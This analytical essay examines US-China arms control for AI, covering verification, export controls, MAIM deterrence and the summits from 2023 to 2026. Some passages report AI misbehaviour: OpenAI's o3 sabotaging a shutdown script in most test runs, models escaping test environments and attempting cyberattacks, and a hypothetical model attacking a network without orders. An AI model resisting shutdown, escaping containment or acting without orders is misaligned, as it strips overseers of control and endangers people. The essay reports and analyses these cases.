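In 2020 Allison and Schmidt compared the United States and China to Apple and Samsung, which competed ruthlessly to sell smartphones even though Samsung was Apple's largest supplier of components. The example shows that rivals can cooperate, but the two companies have courts to enforce their contracts, and neither can destroy the other by force. The comparison also fits AI rather badly, because Washington restricts the advanced chips that Chinese developers want most from the United States.

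Allison's doubts that Washington can restrain American AI companies create another problem for arms control. He dismissed the idea of nationalizing the leading companies as "sheer fantasy", and expected that, without a catastrophe, Washington would have no more success in limiting AI than it had with social media. If he is right, the United States has little to offer Beijing in return for Chinese restraint. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, report that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have since called for slower development, after unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

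### Checking compliance

Countries can use satellites to count the missiles limited by a treaty, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that an AI-guided weapon may look identical to one without AI, and that its owner can change the software after an inspection. They discuss four ways around this problem.

| Approach | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive inspection | Outsiders examine military software, or devices report any change to it | Access can expose military secrets, and continuous monitoring needs better technology |
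| Limits on physical features | A ban on all small armed drones, with or without AI | Countries must also give up the simpler versions |
| Rules for visible behaviour | Autonomous ships follow agreed rules near other vessels | Useless for hidden systems, and an update can change the behaviour |
| Limits on computing | Restrictions on the chips needed to train large models | Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a trained model needs far fewer to run |

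Limits on computing are best suited to frontier models, because training one takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, which is hard to do with a few smuggled boxes of chips. But a fixed limit becomes less effective over time. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months. A limit that prevented dangerous models one year might allow them a few years later, so the two governments would have to keep lowering it.

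Some promises need less checking than others. In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Lamberth and Scharre consider it almost impossible for a rival to check whether the other side is keeping such limits. The promise is still somewhat credible because neither leader has much reason to want a machine that can start a nuclear war. A promise to slow down frontier research lacks this credibility because a secret violation could bring a large advantage.

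### Export controls and partnership

*AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, raises a political objection. The United States wants China's help in keeping dangerous AI from spreading, but its export controls treat China as one of the countries that must not get AI. The institute's researchers think Beijing is unlikely to accept both. As a first step, they suggest adding AI models to the work of the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

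American writers have proposed several ways of handling the conflict. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping export controls off the agenda and limiting the talks to a modest exchange of technical practices, such as ways to prevent cyberattacks and the misuse of AI for weapons. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, favours narrow talks combined with maximum pressure. Goldstein and Salib think China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that Washington threaten to throttle China's AI development, then drop the threat in exchange for limits on both countries.

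The Cold War gives these writers some support. Washington signed arms treaties with Moscow even though the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc for four decades. But the Soviet Union could already destroy the United States when it accepted the limits of 1972, while American chip controls are meant to keep China from reaching an equal position in AI. Goldstein and Salib's plan addresses this problem most directly, but it depends on Beijing believing that Washington would lift the pressure after a deal.

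### How far the nuclear comparison goes

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, doubts that the whole nuclear arms control model can be applied to AI. Governments tightly guard nuclear weapons, whereas companies build AI and sell it for almost every purpose. Much of it is also easy to replicate once someone has paid for the original research. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force. Allison moved in the same direction. In 2023 he and Kissinger called the differences between AI and nuclear weapons at least as significant as the similarities, and by 2024 he thought the differences were more important.

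McNamara would keep several smaller ideas from the nuclear age. Governments could track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, and license companies whose useful products have dangerous side effects. He also recommends a Cold War method in which one power makes a limited concession, invites the others to match it, and makes more if they do. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to go first, since it trails in AI and cares less about military advantage. But a concession from a power that is already behind gives the United States and China little reason to respond.

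Nuclear arms control, the model for Allison's proposal, has since deteriorated. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, attributes this partly to Russia's war in Ukraine and partly to American concern about China's growing arsenal. The institute's researchers doubt that the old treaty system can return in a world of three major nuclear powers. But they think the use of AI in nuclear forces, the narrowest issue in Allison's proposal, may offer more room for agreement than other nuclear or AI issues do.

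### The case against an agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) believe that an agreement would harm the United States. They expect American courts to hold American companies to a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party lets its own companies ignore it. They also think China wants limits because it is behind in models and hardware and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record of cheating as precedents. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is another example, though they don't mention it.

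They see verification as nearly hopeless because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. They want the United States to deny China chips, cloud access, software and talent, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

Their warning about cheating is a good reason to refuse an unverified pause. It has much less force against a narrow agreement, because a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons would not slow American companies at all. Their claim that inspectors could never monitor computing is also inconsistent with their own policy, which requires Washington to find out where chips go and who rents them. They admit that the present controls leak badly. If the United States could fix those leaks, it would also learn a good deal about how to verify limits on large training runs, although chips made in China would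 remain a problem.

Dodge and Hochberg further weaken their case for speed by citing a test in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It did so in 79 of 100 runs when it had no explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it had one. They conclude that AI models are developing, in lay terms, "a mind of their own". The tests were contrived, but anyone who takes them this seriously has a reason to want more caution in both countries, since an uncontrollable model from either country could harm Americans.

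### A later answer to the plateau question

Schmidt returned to the question of a plateau five years after he and Allison had failed to find one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A country that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to dominate every other country. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each government would hesitate to try for sole control.

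MAIM's name recalls MAD, but MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM a country attacks before its rival has used the new weapon, or even finished it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

A government must therefore know how close its rival is, and Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it can. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he points out that spies can watch chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. A government could also misread a stockpile of chips for an ordinary cloud service as a bid for superintelligence, and attack a project that posed no threat. The resulting war would stem from misperception,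 much like the wars Allison describes in his account of the trap.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage may not deter a country, because it would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that isn't deterred would still have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. They think poor intelligence about rivals would endanger any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. To reduce the danger, they recommend inspections, regular talks, and a warning that rivals will step in if AI systems begin to design their successors without human help.

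That is a fair defence of the inspections and talks, but they are largely the arms control that Kissinger and Allison had already proposed, and they have the same verification problems. The threat of sabotage gives governments a stronger reason to accept inspections and talks, but unlike MAD, it also gives a frightened government a reason to strike early.

Mueller has since proposed a different approach to stability. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the Cold War, but they want to deter conflict by making AI development more resilient. This is closer to the logic of MAD, in which a country that can survive an attack has less need to strike first. The strategy would help most if a country could also tolerate coming second in AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja fear that no country could.

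## What the two governments did, 2023 to 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California about a month after Kissinger and Allison published their proposals, and AI was on the agenda. Since then the two governments have agreed twice to hold talks on AI and once that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these agreements limits the models either country can build.

### Biden and Xi

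The California meeting took place on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco. According to the White House, the leaders affirmed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. They also agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which China had cut off in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker, visited Taiwan. They did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post had reported beforehand that they would.

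Officials held the promised talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. In 2023, Australian researchers had predicted much the same clash. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office in January 2025.

Biden and Xi made the nuclear pledge at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. It has no expiry date, so it did not lapse as the Geneva talks did, but it is a political statement, not a treaty. The United States had already adopted the same rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the achievement was getting China to state it too.

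### Washington, September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, beginning in Beijing in May. That summit led to a Board of Trade to manage commerce between the two countries. Most of the progress on AI came in September, when Xi made a state visit to Washington.

Trade officials did the groundwork. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman describing a "first dialogue" on AI during trade consultations shortly before the summit. It was the first only under that arrangement, since the Geneva talks had taken place two years earlier, but the wording suggests that the governments started again rather than reviving the Geneva series. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led for the United States, told an American broadcaster that the two sides had already agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*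 (2026).

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. Early reports spoke of no new results on AI, probably because neither government had yet published any. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) went online just before midnight on 25 September, Washington time, and China confirmed the AI agreements the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both texts, which largely match:

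| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergencies | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not just for systems far more capable than humans. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government still kept writing "AI". The disagreement is trivial in itself, but it is a poor start for officials who must next agree on what counts as an incident.

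They have not publicly settled that question. Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of event would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The commitment is to exchange views and set up a line of communication, and neither text requires a government to report anything, test a model or slow its research.

A Chinese commentary from October gives some idea of the work left over. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that both sides planned to take up specifics in November. The commentary lists three subjects for that session:

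- A shared scale of AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.
- Rules for reporting incidents, covering the deadline, the information to share and the consequences of staying silent.
- A place for AI in the wider relationship between the two countries, with more countries taking part.

The second subject would make the channel more like arms control, because a government that hid an escaped model would be breaking a rule. It is also the hardest to enforce. A government may not know that a company's model has escaped, and if it does know, reporting the escape could reveal how advanced the model is.

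At the summit, the two governments also promised to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum has less to do with AI than the summit's AI channel does, but it bears more directly on the trap. In Allison's account, accidents and third parties draw unwilling rivals into war, and a call between commanders after a collision near Taiwan could stop that escalation. The AI channel could do the same for a narrower class of accidents, such as an American model attacking a Chinese network without orders.

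### Shenzhen and the November session

On 10 November Bessent said the next summit, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same article, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

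Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. The account mentions no new agreement on AI, but the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xi calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

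BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a bigger result, but the claim is doubtful. Xi had just asked for more coordination, so Xinhua would have had every reason to publicise such an agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI. The two leaders may well have discussed guardrails without agreeing on any.

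It is also unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. Bessent's remarks suggest that officials meant to hold it around the summit. But on 24 November, five days after the leaders met, a caption to an essay by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the session as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the session took place or that anyone had used the incident channel. Officials may have met privately, but if they did not, the dialogue missed its first deadline.

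Trump and Xi are on friendly terms, but the wider relationship around these talks is fragile. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That is a weak guarantee, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and the Geneva talks did not outlast Biden's. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, the Beijing think tank where Allison's critic Gao works, found the working groups and military contacts more reassuring. He told the Associated Press, in a report republished by Fortune, that they suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Washington introduced its rule on renting chips abroad on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

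### The other three proposals

The summits roughly match the first of Kissinger and Allison's four proposals, that the leaders should talk about AI in person. The two governments' actions match the other three less closely.

They wanted Biden and Xi to appoint a joint advisory group of scientists. Neither government is known to have done so. Researchers have organized similar meetings themselves. Leading Chinese and Western computer scientists have met since October 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Yuyuan Tantian interviewed a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries. Such meetings can produce ideas, but their members cannot tell a president what the other president's scientists have privately conceded, which was the purpose of having the leaders appoint the group.

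The third proposal was an American commission to design mandatory safeguards, including tests before release. Biden's executive order of October 2023 met part of this proposal by requiring developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. If Bessent's plan to compare testing methods goes ahead, the United States will discuss with China a practice it stopped requiring in that form at home.

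An international agency for AI looks further off than it did in 2023. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI, but gave neither the power to inspect. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen make it very unlikely that his administration would accept an agency with that power.

### Xi's version of the trap

Xi has used Allison's phrase "Thucydides Trap" for more than a decade, but his emphasis has changed. In Seattle in 2015 he said that no such trap existed, but that great powers might create one for themselves through repeated miscalculation. He told a group of American senators in October 2023 that the trap was not inevitable, and said in Lima a year later that it was not a historical inevitability. According to de Guzman (2026), in *Xi Warns Trump of ‘Thucydides’ Trap’*, Xi asked Trump in Beijing in May 2026 whether their countries could avoid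 drifting towards war. De Guzman calls the trap China's favourite Greek reference for relations with the United States. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting uses "strategic stability" instead of the phrase.

Allison also thinks war is avoidable, so he and Xi disagree less about the outcome than about the cause of the danger. Allison thinks the shift in power itself creates the danger, even when nobody has made a mistake, and that leaders on both sides must work unusually hard to contain it. Xi treats the trap as something the powers can choose to avoid, and attributes the danger to misjudgement.

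This difference determines who has to change. In Allison's account, a rising power frightens its rival by its growth and demands, whatever its intentions, so China would have to moderate some of its demands and the United States would have to give up some of its privileges. If the danger is only misjudgement, China can keep growing and arming as before, provided Americans learn to see it correctly. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan. Xinhua reported no matching concession from China.

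Xi's version still has some merit, because a leader who tells his own officials that war is avoidable gives them a reason to keep negotiating. It would be far more worrying if he quoted Allison's finding that 12 of his 16 cases ended in war.

### Allison in 2025 and 2026

Allison has shifted his emphasis towards how peace lasts. In *Foreign Affairs* in November 2025, he and James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, described the eight decades since 1945 as an extraordinarily long period without a war between great powers, and warned that it might end. At Davos in January 2026, he was more hopeful about China and the United States because he thought they deterred each other militarily and economically.

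The September summit gave some support to the economic part of this argument. The governments extended their trade truce, and the White House reported continuing work on rare earths. Both sides had sought an agreement after finding that they could hurt each other badly.

It is unclear how AI fits into this picture of stability, since Allison and Schmidt had found no plateau in the AI race in 2020. The deterrents Allison described at Davos come from outside AI, and they may not hold if AI lets one country escape them, for instance by finding the other's submarines or replacing its rare earths. Allison remains interested in the race, and moderated the Harvard forum with Sullivan in October 2026.

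### How much influence?

Allison has clearly influenced how leaders talk. He popularised the phrase that Xi uses, and was among the American executives and scholars whom Xi received in Beijing in March 2024. Kissinger, who had even better access, met Xi in Beijing in July 2023, three months before the article on arms control appeared and four months before the Woodside summit.

Either man's influence on the agreements on AI is much harder to show. Officials were already preparing the Woodside meeting when the article came out, and AI was an obvious subject for it. Two weeks before the meeting, China had joined the United States and other countries in signing a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. The nuclear pledge in Lima repeated an American policy that was a year older than the article. Allison's audience with Xi came after Woodside, so it could not have influenced that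 meeting, though it could have had some effect on the later ones.

A more immediate explanation for the agreements of September 2026 is that AI models had by then broken out of test environments and attempted cyberattacks, and prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter rules. Commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which Allison and Schmidt had also mentioned in 2020. But the comparison is a common one, and anyone looking for a precedent would probably have found it.

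Better evidence of influence would be an official crediting Kissinger and Allison, or an agreement copying an unusual feature of their plan. The governments have not adopted the joint advisory group, the most distinctive of the early steps they proposed. Kissinger may have persuaded Xi in July 2023 that AI belonged on the agenda. The public record is consistent with that, but it would be much the same if he had not.

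### A warning or a prophecy?

Allison intends the Thucydides Trap as a warning, and there is a good precedent for such a warning working. Shortly before the Cuban Missile Crisis, John F. Kennedy read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of how Europe's governments blundered into war in 1914. During the crisis he told his brother Robert that he did not want anyone to write a comparable book about October 1962. He gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time and room to retreat. Xi's repeated use of the phrase suggests that he, too, finds it useful for telling American presidents that war is a real danger and that neither side wants it.

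Joseph Nye, Allison's colleague at Harvard, raised the opposite worry in the 1990s, before Allison's book, arguing that a belief in inevitable conflict can help to cause it. If each country expects to fight the other, each will make reasonable preparations, and the other will take them as proof that it was right. Gao's complaint that the theory encourages American officials to fight early is a sharper form of the same argument.

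Nobody has measured either effect, and recent events fit both. The two leaders, who both know the theory, met three times in a year and agreed to improve their crisis communications, while their governments kept restricting each other's supplies of chips and rare earths. Both sides had strong reasons to do all of this regardless of the theory.

The likely effect of Allison's argument depends on which part of it a leader absorbs. Tuchman described particular errors, such as rigid mobilisation plans, that Kennedy could avoid repeating. Allison's account of third parties and accidents is useful in the same way. His count of past wars offers no such guidance, and a leader who takes it as a forecast has more reason to prepare for war than to prevent it.

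For AI, the greater risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy probably comes from the claim that China is about to overtake the United States. Trump has said that beating China is the main goal in AI, and he cited the American lead as his reason for resisting guardrails. A president can think this without believing in the trap. If each government refuses safeguards because it fears the other will pull ahead, both will have less protection against the accidents their new channel is supposed to handle.
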